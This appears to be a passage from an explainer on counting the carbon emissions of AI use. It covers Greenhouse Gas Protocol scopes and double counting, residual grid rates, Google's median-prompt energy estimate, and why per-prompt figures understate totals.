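Suppose a gas plant emits one tonne of carbon dioxide while powering a cloud company's data centre, which is running an AI model for a bank. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, all three companies report that tonne. The power company lists it under scope 1, which covers a company's own chimneys and vehicles, the cloud company under scope 2, for purchased electricity, and the bank under scope 3, for emissions elsewhere in its supply chain. If an AI developer rents the servers and sells the model to the bank, the developer also reports the tonne under scope 3.

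Each account is sound for its own purpose. The power company could burn cleaner fuel, the cloud company could install more efficient chips, and the bank could use a smaller model. If the chips halve the electricity needed, all three companies can correctly report a reduction of half a tonne. Adding the accounts together would count the same emissions three times, giving incorrect totals of three tonnes emitted or one and a half tonnes saved. To get the total for a group of companies, an analyst can add up scope 1 emissions alone, provided the group includes the power plants.

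Some emissions can also go uncounted. In the invented grid, the data centre claims 10 MWh of wind power and reports zero emissions. If the other customers still apply the grid's average rate to their 100 MWh, they report 18.2 tonnes. The gas plants emitted 20 tonnes, so 1.8 tonnes appear in no customer's account. The remedy is to calculate a separate rate for everyone else that excludes wind power already claimed. Here that rate is 0.2 tonnes per MWh, which brings the customers' total to 20 tonnes.

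### Small queries and large totals

In August 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and caused 0.03 grams of emissions, measured on a market basis. Using the rates in the EPA's calculator, the electricity alone would cause about 0.1 grams at the average rate and 0.15 grams at the marginal rate. A billion such prompts a day would need only about 10 MW of continuous power, less than 0.05% of the data centre demand in PJM's latest forecast.

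However, the median describes a typical prompt, and a few heavy tasks can use most of the electricity. Suppose 99 people each send a prompt that uses 0.24 watt-hours, while one person runs an AI agent for an hour and uses 100 watt-hours. The median is still 0.24, but the average is 1.24, about five times as high, and the agent accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Google's estimate also leaves out model training, images and video, and data centres do a great deal of work other than answering queries.

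Electricity use per prompt can fall while total use rises. Google reported that the electricity used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. If people had sent 50 times as many prompts by the end of that year, total use would still have grown by about half. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the electricity used by data centres of all kinds worldwide caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

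Someone asking a chatbot a question can reasonably ignore the 0.24 watt-hours it uses, but a company deciding whether to build a data centre can't rely on that number, because it has to plan for billions of prompts together, for the busiest hour of the day and for tasks that may not exist yet. As in Kagan's example of buying chickens, most prompts don't change how many servers a company buys, but a few lead it to order another rack. The expected effect of a prompt therefore includes a small share of that rack and of the power plant that supplies it.
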